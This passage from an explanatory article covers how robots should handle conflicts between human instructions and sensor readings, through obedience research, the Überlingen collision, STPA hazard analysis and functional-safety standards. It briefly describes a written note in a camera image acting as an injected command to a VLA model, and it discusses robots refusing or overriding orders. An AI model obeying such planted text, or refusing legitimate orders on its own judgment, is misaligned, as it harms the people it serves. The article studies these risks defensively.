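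However, the robot had no way to check the promise. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The rules also treat harm as either possible or not, so a single sentence can move the robot from refusal to full compliance. Under the expected-loss rule, if a fall has a loss of 100 and standing still has a loss of 1, the robot should step off only if the chance of a catch is above 99%.

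A robot could look for evidence before relying on an assurance. If a person promises to catch it, for example, it could check for a pair of hands below the table edge. The assurance should also expire, since the person may leave the room. The demonstration was only a proof of concept, with hand-written explanations for the refusals and no systematic tests.

### Orders as evidence of what someone wants

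A person can also give a bad order without being wrong about any fact. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer the person's preferences and then does whatever would satisfy them best. They model the person as choosing good orders more often than bad ones:

$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{Q(a;\theta)/\beta}$$

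Here $Q$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with preferences $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how erratic the person is. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, the person orders the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot in this model chooses the action with the highest value averaged over its beliefs about $\theta$. This is the expected-loss rule applied to uncertainty about preferences instead of uncertainty about a burner. On average, such a robot never does worse than one that obeys every order, and it does better if the person sometimes errs. It can learn what the person generally wants from many noisy orders, and so recognise an order that doesn't fit. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's advantage grew as it learned, while its obedience fell until it followed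 only the best orders. The robot took longer to learn what more erratic people wanted, but they gained more from its help in the end.

The result can reverse if the robot's model of the person leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot knows that its owner values speed and clean dishes, but has no concept of allergies. The owner asks for a bowl at the back of the cupboard because the nearer one has had nuts in it. The robot takes the order for a mistake and brings the nearer bowl. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm: they made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

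Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features in a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each could be the best choice under any preferences in the model. If orders often fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

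This advice doesn't settle the burner conflict, because it comes from a model in which the person and the robot both see the true state of the world and only the person knows what the person wants. The kitchen robot has a sensor reading that its owner may not know about, so it has less reason to defer to the owner about the burner than about where the bowl should go.

### The collision over Überlingen

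On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, issues a command to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The systems on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The air traffic controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it.

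BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
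| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, but it was to their left. He was working alone at two workstations, with the main telephone system switched off and a third aircraft to guide in to land.

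The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. International guidance was inconsistent too. Two months after the accident, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sent a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), quoting its 1997 training guidance, which already told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. But according to BFU, ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement.

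Controllers had given instructions that contradicted collision-avoidance advisories before the mid-air collision over Überlingen. In January 2001, two large aircraft nearly collided over Japan after a controller gave such an instruction. *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL was already preparing when the Überlingen collision happened, describes another such instruction.

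ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the agency's procedures, which it then strengthened to require pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and ICAO ranks stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings above it. The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also binds the controller, who must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

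### When a fixed priority is better

A fixed priority will sometimes favour the wrong source, but it is still better than case-by-case judgement if people would choose wrongly more often. Suppose the advisory is the right guide in 99 of 100 conflicts, and a crew with half a minute to decide picks the right guide in 90. Following the advisory every time would reduce wrong choices from ten to one.

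The advisory is also based on better information about this danger. FlightGlobal reports that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller may not know that the other crew has received an advisory to descend.

In the Überlingen collision, the most important reason for a fixed priority was coordination. Each crew's advisory works only if the other crew follows its own, so a crew that uses its own judgement can defeat an advisory the other is following correctly. TCAS could reverse both advisories only if, among other conditions, the height difference in the new direction was more than 100 feet. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse the advisories. The BFU concluded that the system's design allows only one procedure, which is to follow the advisory at once.

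Few of these reasons apply to the bowl. The robot usually has time to take another reading, and no other robot relies on its choice. A fixed priority makes more sense when a person reaches in front of a moving arm, because there is little time and the person relies on the arm to stop. Engineers derive such priorities from hazard analysis.

However, a rule that always ranked sensors above people would be dangerous. The crew of the A321 near Pamplona, for example, had to overrule the plane's frozen sensors. The collision rule is much narrower. An advisory comes within about 35 seconds of the closest approach and covers only vertical movement, and the crew returns to the controller's instructions afterwards. A similarly narrow rule in a kitchen could stop the robot from putting plastic on a burner that reads hot until it had made an independent check, but wouldn't let it choose a different burner.

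### Overriding a refusal

Suppose the robot refuses and the owner says, "Do it anyway." Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a robot should give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others. The table shows their answers, with kitchen examples added.

| Reason for refusing | Kitchen example | Can the user override it? |
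|---|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | There is no white bowl | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | The user asks for a very hot pan | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | The robot would carry hot oil past a child | No |
| It is unsafe for the robot | The oven would damage its gripper | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | The user wants old oil poured into a street drain | Yes |
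| It is inefficient | The dishwasher is about to wash the same cup | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show authorisation and accept liability. For illegal or unethical acts, the user must also understand which norm the robot would be breaking, and may need to discuss it with the robot. The rule for these acts is the easiest to dispute, because an illegal act often harms people other than the person who accepted liability.

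Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about the user's own safety. Their table lets the user override, but elsewhere they say nobody should be able to when obeying would directly cause serious harm to the user or someone else. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light while a car is running the red. The owner doesn't know about the car, so they haven't accepted that risk.

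The same distinction applies to the burner. An owner who says, "I know it's hot, put it there anyway," has accepted the loss of the bowl, but one who repeats, "It is off," has only restated the disputed premise, and the robot should treat that as weak evidence. Even informed consent covers only the risk to the owner. If the plastic could start a fire in a block of flats, refusing also protects other people, so the stricter row of the table should apply.

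People may also give in to a robot when they shouldn't. In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in *Scientific American*, a Nao robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower of cans it appeared to have built. Of the 23 people who heard the protests, 12 left the tower standing, whereas everyone in a group that heard no protests had the robot knock it down. Those 12 gave in even though the order was harmless, so the right to override a mistaken refusal may be of little use if people hesitate to insist.

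### Speakers without authority

The safety of an override depends on how well the robot judges the authority of the person giving it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, describe three ways in which a robot can misjudge this. It might follow a stranger who asks it to come along but has no authority over it. It might leave the common area of a care home, where it is on duty, to help a resident who has some authority over it but not enough to take it off its duties. Or it might tear a plank from a neighbour's fence because a contractor asked for one more plank, although the contractor's authority to request planks doesn't extend to the neighbour's property.

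Text in the scene can also look like a command. A note on the cupboard might read, "Put everything on the left burner," and the model would receive it as part of the camera image. The note could be a reminder for someone else, a joke or a deliberate attack. It may be useful evidence about the kitchen, but its wording gives it no authority, even if it is signed with the owner's name.

A typical VLA model has no separate input for who is giving an instruction. If an intruder and the owner type the same instruction in the same scene, the model receives the same input and has no basis to treat them differently. A system outside the model therefore has to establish who is giving the instruction and what that person may request, for example by requiring a login before it accepts an override.

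## How does hazard analysis turn conflicts into rules?

A login can establish who is speaking, but engineers still have to decide in advance what the robot will do for that person and under what conditions. They derive such rules through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits conflicts between instructions and sensors because it covers people and software as well as hardware. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

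1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why those actions might occur.

Engineers then invert each unsafe action to get a written constraint. For example, if braking during take-off is unsafe, the brake controller must not brake during take-off.

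### Accidents in which nothing fails

In an older method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. An FMEA of the kitchen robot would include a stuck thermal sensor and a jammed gripper, but it can miss accidents in which every part works.

Leveson and Thomas describe one such accident, in which a command also conflicted with sensor readings. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software blocks reverse thrust while the aircraft is in the air, so it blocked the pilots' command. The pilots expected reverse thrust and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it ran into a highway embankment.

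Two instructions can also conflict without a fault. In a 2025 master's thesis listed by MIT, Wataru Suzuki applied STPA to a plan for partly automated high-speed trains in Japan. In one scenario, a spoken instruction contradicts a signal and delays the driver's response.

A bowl can also melt on the stove without any component failing. The owner says truthfully that the burner is off, the sensor correctly reads 180°C, the VLA model follows the instruction as trained, and the arm puts the bowl exactly where the model's output specifies.

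### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is anything that the people involved find unacceptable. In the kitchen, the losses are injury, fire, a ruined bowl and a task left undone. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. It has to be something the designer can control, so the hot burner itself doesn't count. Three hazards cover the example:

- H1: plastic touches a surface hot enough to melt it, or stays above one.
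- H2: the robot lets go of a load that can fall.
- H3: the robot fails to carry out a valid and safe instruction.

H3 is there because a robot that refused everything would otherwise pass the analysis.

In the control structure, the owner is at the top and gives instructions to the VLA model. The model sends chunks of actions to the arm controller, which drives the motors. Feedback goes the other way. The arm controller sends joint positions to the model, the thermal sensor sends it the burner's temperature, and the owner watches the arm.

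This sketch shows some gaps. The owner never receives the temperature reading and gives the instruction without it. The arm controller doesn't receive the reading either, so it can't stop a movement because of heat.

Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure doesn't assume obedience. The line from the owner to the model means only that the owner can give instructions, which the model should sometimes disregard. Each controller acts on a process model, its beliefs about what it controls. In the owner's process model, the burner is cool, but the sensor's feedback contradicts this.

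*RL-STPA* (2026) points out that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural policies. An engineer can often find a conventional controller's process model in its code. A VLA model's process model of the burner is somewhere in its internal states, so a cautious analyst assumes that the VLA model could output any movement the arm can make.

### Unsafe actions at the stove

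There are four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to two of the robot's actions.

| How the action is unsafe | "Place bowl" | "Pause" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The burner is cool, but the robot keeps holding the bowl (H3) | The burner is hot, but the robot keeps lowering the bowl (H1) |
| Given | The robot places the bowl while the burner is hot (H1) | The robot pauses with the bowl just above a hot burner (H1) |
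| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot opens its gripper before the bowl rests on anything (H2) | The robot pauses only after the bowl has touched the hot burner (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot stops with the bowl balanced on the edge of the stove and lets go (H2) | The robot resumes before the burner has cooled (H1), or stays paused long after it has (H3) |

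Each entry describes the burner's actual state and leaves out what anyone believes about it. Placing plastic on a hot burner is unsafe whether the owner was mistaken, the sensor was faulty or the model ignored both.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", which means every unsafe action belongs to one of them. The proof doesn't cover the situations in which an action is unsafe, so the analyst still has to identify those.

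STPA also considers the worst case, whereas the expected-loss rule multiplies each loss by its probability. An engineer using STPA can so write "the robot must not place plastic on a hot burner" without knowing how often owners are wrong about burners. But STPA doesn't determine how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a melted bowl.

### From scenarios to constraints

The fourth step asks why the robot would place the bowl on a hot burner. Leveson and Thomas's general causes include several that fit the kitchen:

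- Another controller gives an unsafe command, as when the owner asks for the bowl on a burner that is off but still hot.
- The decision-making is flawed. For example, the model receives the reading but completes the task it learned for that scene.
- The feedback is wrong, late or missing. A cable may come loose, for instance, and the software may fill the gap with a default of 20°C.
- The command is right but the execution isn't, as when the arm controller's position estimate is off and the bowl ends up on the neighbouring burner.

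They warn against listing causes one at a time, because accidents often need a combination. Suppose steam blocks the thermal sensor and the software keeps repeating its last good reading, taken before anyone started cooking. The owner then turns the burner off and asks the robot to put the bowl there. The burner is still hot, but the owner's request and the reading both suggest it is cool, so the robot has no conflict to detect.

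An engineer could write these constraints, with figures that would need testing:

1. The robot must not put a plastic object on a burner unless every temperature consistent with the current reading is below 60°C.
2. If the latest reading is missing or more than one second old, the robot must treat the temperature as unknown and must not place the object.
3. No instruction may raise or remove the limit in constraint 1. If someone says that the bowl is heatproof, the robot must confirm this before it applies a different limit.
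4. If the robot pauses with an object above a hot surface, it must keep its grip and move the object clear within two seconds.
5. If the robot hasn't placed the bowl within ten seconds of reaching the stove, it must tell the owner why.

The second constraint covers the blocked sensor if the software records when the sensor took each reading, not when it last repeated that reading. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, recommends attaching a source, time and verification status to spoken claims and stored facts. If Charlie said ten minutes ago that a door was locked, the robot has a record of what Charlie said but hasn't verified that the door is locked now. An age limit doesn't catch a sensor that takes new readings but is stuck at one value, so the robot also needs a second source of evidence.

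The third constraint prevents a persistent owner from persuading the robot to exceed its limit. A designer who wants to let owners sacrifice their own bowls can add that exception in advance.

None of these constraints requires the robot to work out whether the owner or the sensor is right. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the robot will wait unnecessarily, but the fifth constraint ensures that the owner learns why. The constraints do not specify which component enforces them.

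### Why one robot should obey in some conflicts and stop in others

The right response depends on how severe the harm would be and whether the robot could still undo it. The same robot might handle four conflicts in four ways:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | "Bring me the white bowl," but there is only a black one: bring it and say so | "Pour away the old milk," but the carton is dated next week: ask first |
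| Serious harm | "Run the tap, the drain is open," but the plug is in: run it, watch the water and turn it off in time | "Put the plastic bowl on the left burner, it is off," but the burner reads hot: keep the bowl clear and check |

An action that is easy to undo gives the robot time to collect more evidence. If the owner is right about the drain, the water won't rise, and the robot loses nothing by obeying. Obeying is safe only while the robot keeps watching the water, because a flood is much harder to undo than a full sink. The engineer therefore needs another constraint, such as "if the water comes within five centimetres of the rim, the robot must turn off the tap."

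### When stopping causes the harm

Half of the stove table covers pausing, because a robot that stops can still cause harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They let OpenVLA-OFT begin a task, then handed control to a version they had trained not to do that task. Some versions never turned on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over midway.

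A robot can leave a prohibited task unfinished and still drop what it is holding. Averaged over three LIBERO suites, the original model completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs and had a physical incident, such as a drop, in 12.1%. One method trained the model to avoid prohibited actions while it practised permitted tasks. This cut completion to 11.7% but raised incidents to 27.5%, so measuring completion alone would make the robot look much safer than before.

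Liu and colleagues got better results by teaching the model what to do instead. They took demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaced every action with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. The retrained model completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of runs and had no recorded incidents. Its success rate on permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% in one suite and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another.

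They used the method only for tasks where a scripted test had shown that holding still was safe. Holding still would be wrong above a hot burner, where the fourth constraint requires the arm to move away.

Robots that hold people raise the same problem. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and a related method to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients who can't hold the position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support them during the exposure because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions and from people or software misreading the system's state, without any component failure.

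A patient can say "stop" to halt MammoBot's arms. The robot then stays still but keeps monitoring its state so that the operator can recover safely. A separate emergency stop disables the motors. Saying "stop" does not make the robot let go, because the patient could fall if the arms went limp. Letting go has its own conditions and happens after the last image, when the arms become less rigid for a few seconds until staff take over.

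### Can anyone list the hazards of open-ended language?

Conventional hazard analysis often begins with a list of a system's functions. A VLA model accepts any sentence, so no one can list all its functions, and critics doubt that anyone can list its hazards either.

STPA avoids part of this problem because it starts from losses. An owner can ask for the bowl in many ways, but every request ends with the gripper opening over the same burner, so the first constraint covers every wording. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

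The situations are harder to list, because ordinary things can be dangerous in combination. A rose is harmless to most objects a robot might carry, but its thorns can pop a balloon. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, use a language model to search for such combinations. Their system works in two stages:

1. It picks out the people, objects and activities in a scenario and looks up their physical attributes in a rule base that experts wrote. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", the child brings sudden sideways movement and the delivery brings a need for stability. A language model then works out how up to three such factors could combine to cause harm.
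2. It retrieves relevant parts of safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, along with the robot's physical limits. A language model uses these to write a safety requirement that engineers can test.

In the soup example, ARGOS found that an emergency stop to avoid the child could throw hot soup on the child. The resulting requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

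Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety then scored each of 108 sampled scenarios out of ten, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | Physically realistic | Finds rare risks | Useful for writing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain prompt | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Language model, told to reason step by step | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
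| ARGOS | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model worse at finding rare risks. In a case about delivering hot water, the model repeated versions of "someone might slip" six times. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated the step-by-step answers better at finding rare risks than the plain answers. Overall, the judge scored scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did.

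The evidence for the finished requirements is weaker, because only the language model scored them. The full system scored 7.97 out of ten, and 7.85 without the safety standards. With the standards but no attributes, the score was 7.28, slightly below the 7.38 for a plain prompt. So most of the benefit seems to come from the attributes experts supplied.

These scores measure the quality of the hazards ARGOS found, but not how many it missed. A danger that depends on an attribute missing from the rule base is easy to overlook. A team of experts also couldn't review every combination of attributes, since 100 attributes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

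Another approach is to analyse each instruction when it arrives. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model receives the command and descriptions of the scene, the user and the robot. The model checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at three levels: the task, the environment and the user. The task-level check ignores context, so it could flag plastic on a stove even if the scene description wrongly says that the burner is cold. Designers don't have to predict the instruction, but the language model has to detect the danger before the robot moves.

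### How far to trust an analysis written by a language model

Language models can list more hazards than people can easily check. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, had GPT-4o analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards within minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 with a person supervising. Hong and colleagues conclude that developers still have to judge which suggestions are relevant and important.

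Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that hazard analysis tools that use language models can cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their own tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and way the action could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Automatic checks then look for vague wording and unverified standards, and the tool won't produce a report for distribution until the errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

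The slots make the model write an answer for every type, but the answers can still be wrong. For "pause, given", it could write "not applicable, because stopping is always safe", and the analysis would look complete. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, not replace them.

Designers can also list what the robot may do, rather than what it may not. Khalastchi's team did this with an office robot called Alice. A language model matched free wording, such as "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?", to a set of approved requests, and the robot could decline anything that didn't match. In the kitchen, a rule might let the robot put only cookware on a burner. That would cover every plastic tub and wooden board the analysts forgot, but the robot would also refuse to put the owner's plastic bowl on the left burner when the burner was cold.

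## What must conventional fusion show to meet a safety standard?

Suppose an engineer builds a circuit to enforce a rule from the hazard analysis that plastic stays off the burner unless the burner is below 60°C. Two sensors measure the burner's temperature, and a high reading from either one stops the arm from lowering the bowl. The circuit performs a safety function because its failure would immediately raise the risk of a burn or a fire. To claim that the circuit meets a safety standard, its manufacturer must estimate how often the hardware will fail and show that the design is free of serious mistakes.

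IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own versions of it. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related controls of machines, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that a system causes even when nothing in it has failed.

### Counting dangerous failures

IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 both grade a safety function by its average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from working, as when a burner sensor sticks at 20°C. A sensor stuck at 209°C only makes the robot wait unnecessarily.

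The grades in IEC 61508 are safety integrity levels (SIL), and those in ISO 13849-1 are performance levels (PL). *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the limits for PL, and Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives those for SIL. These limits apply to functions that the machine needs more than once a year.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
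|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

The level a function needs depends on the risk. Pilz's *IEC 62061* explains the scoring in the machinery version of IEC 61508. The designer scores the severity of the injury, then adds up separate scores for how often people are near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is and how hard it is to avoid. In one example, a severity of 3 and scores of 4, 5 and 5 lead to SIL 3 or PL e.

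### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks at an unpredictable time, such as when a solder joint cracks. Engineers can't tell which sensor will fail next, but they can estimate the failure rate from the records of many similar parts.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or use of a system. If a programmer types 600 instead of 60 for the temperature limit, every robot with that software will always accept a burner at 300°C. No part has worn out, so there is no failure rate to look up. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating failure rates, covers only random hardware failures and leaves systematic ones to the other requirements of ISO 13849-1.

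Those requirements concern how people do the work. The engineers write a specification, and ideally someone outside the project checks it before the design begins. They choose parts that suit the heat, dust and vibration, test each piece of software separately and then test the whole. They also add safeguards against any remaining mistakes, such as a monitor that stops the machine if the program runs its steps in the wrong order.

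IEC 62061 has separate requirements for a subsystem's architecture, its rate of random failures and its protection against systematic failures. The subsystem must meet all three, so a low rate of random failures can't make up for falling short on the other two. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two standard controllers that check each other but share a power supply. One surge can disable both, however reliable each is on its own.

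Loss of power makes most machines safe but can cause a raised load to fall. Since 2015, ISO 13849-1 has therefore suggested specifying one safety function for when power is available and another for when it isn't. The kitchen robot needs both, because an arm without power can't move the bowl away from a hot burner.

### Categories and diagnostic coverage

ISO 13849-1 also sorts designs into five categories by what happens when a part fails. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), keeps the five categories and the five performance levels. The table follows Hauke and colleagues.

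| Category | Typical design | Effect of one fault | Highest performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the function | b |
| 1 | One channel made of well-tried parts | Can disable the function, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Two channels | Doesn't disable the function, but undetected faults can build up | e |
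| 4 | Two channels with thorough tests | Doesn't disable the function, even if undetected faults build up | e |

Microprocessors generally don't count as well-tried parts, so a single computer can't reach PL c through Category 1. In Category 2, the tests should normally run at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function, because a fault goes unnoticed until the next test.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect:

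$$\text{DC} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{detected}} + \lambda_{\text{undetected}}}$$

Each $\lambda$ is a rate of dangerous failures. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Detection counts only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. Comparing the two burner sensors reveals a sensor stuck at 20°C only once the burner heats up, because both readings look right while it is cold.

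Hauke and colleagues add that running redundant software on one set of hardware generally doesn't protect against hardware faults. By that rule, the vote described earlier, among eight predictions from one VLA model, has only one channel.

### The arithmetic for two channels

For two channels, either of which can trigger the stop, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, give a formula for the number of dangerous failures per hour:

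$$\text{rate} \approx \left[(1-\beta)\lambda\right]^2 \tau + \beta\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is each channel's rate of dangerous failures that the automatic checks miss, and $\tau$ is the time between the full tests that would reveal them. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of these failures that come from a cause shared between channels.

The first term covers independent failures. The chance that a given channel fails between two tests is about $(1-\beta)\lambda\tau$. Squaring this gives the chance that both fail, and dividing the result by $\tau$ gives an hourly rate. The second term covers common-cause failures, which a second channel does not protect against.

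Suppose each channel has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, technicians test the system once a year (every 8,760 hours), and 5% of failures have a common cause:

$$(0.95 \times 10^{-6})^2 \times 8760 + 0.05 \times 10^{-6} \approx 8 \times 10^{-9} + 5 \times 10^{-8} = 5.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is about one dangerous failure in 2,000 years of continuous operation, or five a year in a fleet of 10,000 robots. Common-cause failures make up 86% of the total. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with rates in units of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

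| Case | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total | Performance level, by rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, as above | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 | e |
| Common-cause share of 2% | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | e |
| Common-cause share of 10% | 0.7 | 10 | 10.7 | d |
| Test every month | 0.07 | 5 | 5.1 | e |
| No test in 20 years | 13 | 5 | 18 | d |
| Three channels, stop if two agree | 2.4 | 5 | 7.4 | e |
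| One channel | – | – | 100 | c |

Testing every month instead of every year lowers the total by only 12%, because testing doesn't make common causes any rarer. Mounting one sensor away from the steam would help more. But common causes dominate only because the channels are tested yearly. If nobody tests the channels for 20 years, independent failures contribute more than common causes. The untested case matters because full tests of this kind are unusual in machinery, according to ISO, and the rate table in ISO 13849-1 assumes 20 years of use.

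With three channels and a majority vote, the dangerous failure rate is slightly higher than with two, since any two of the three can fail together, but a single false "hot" reading no longer stops the robot. ISO 13849-1 doesn't cover designs with more than two channels because they are rare in machines.

A rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ falls within PL e, but the design must also fit a suitable category. Category 4 requires automatic checks that catch 99% of dangerous failures. If the checks caught 99% and one dangerous failure per million hours still went undetected in each channel, each channel would fail dangerously about every 14 months. ISO 13849-1 rejects any channel that averages less than three years between dangerous failures, so these channels can't qualify for Category 4. With 60% coverage, each would fail dangerously about once in 46 years, which is reliable enough for Category 3. Category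 3 can also reach PL e, but only with enough diagnostic coverage.

### How well does anyone know the beta factor?

The total depends heavily on $\beta$, the common-cause share, which engineers can rarely measure. ISO 13849-1 instead uses a checklist of eight precautions worth 100 points in all. Designs in Categories 2 to 4 need 65 points, which the standard treats as equivalent to a $\beta$ of 2%. Using different technology in the two channels earns 20 points, keeping their signal paths apart earns 15, and protecting them from harsh surroundings earns 10.

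Two identical burner sensors that steam can block would lose the points for different technology and for protection from their surroundings. They could still pass the checklist with 70 points, despite sharing a weakness much like that of the frozen sensors on the A320. But a careful assessor should object to the steam, because Category B separately requires every part to withstand the conditions it will meet.

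Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a shock that disables several channels at once from a stress, such as humidity, that disables them over time. The difference affects whether a robot can detect a failure by comparing its sensors. If steam blocks one sensor on Monday and the other on Friday, the robot has four days to notice that they disagree, but if a power surge disables both at once, it has no time to do so.

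### What ISO 10218:2025 requires of industrial robots

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. By default, the 2011 edition required safety-related controls to meet PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault. The 2025 edition identifies individual safety functions, such as stopping and limiting speed, and states how reliable they must be.

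The standard also allows people and robots to share a space under certain conditions. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists four arrangements defined in the standard and a related specification, ISO/TS 15066. A robot can stop and stay still while a person is near, move only when a person guides it by hand, slow down as a person approaches, or limit the force of any contact.

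A robot's stop function includes everything from the sensor to the motors. Since a failure in any link disables the whole chain, engineers add up the rates. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop:

| Link in the chain | Dangerous failures per hour, ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that someone has pressed the button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
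| Deciding to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Cutting the power with two switches | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The two methods' rates for the power switches differ by a factor of five, so the figures are less exact than they look. Both totals are still low enough for the highest safety level used for machines.

The robot must also stop before a person can reach the hazard. Ding and colleagues put a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, along the open side of a small work area with a humanoid robot. In the worst case, the robot needed about 1.1 seconds to stop. The standard calculation assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the curtain would have to be at least 1.8 metres from the hazard.

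The whole system could not be certified, because a walking robot falls over if it loses power. Its safe state depends on the software that keeps it balanced, and nobody has established the rate of dangerous failures for that software.

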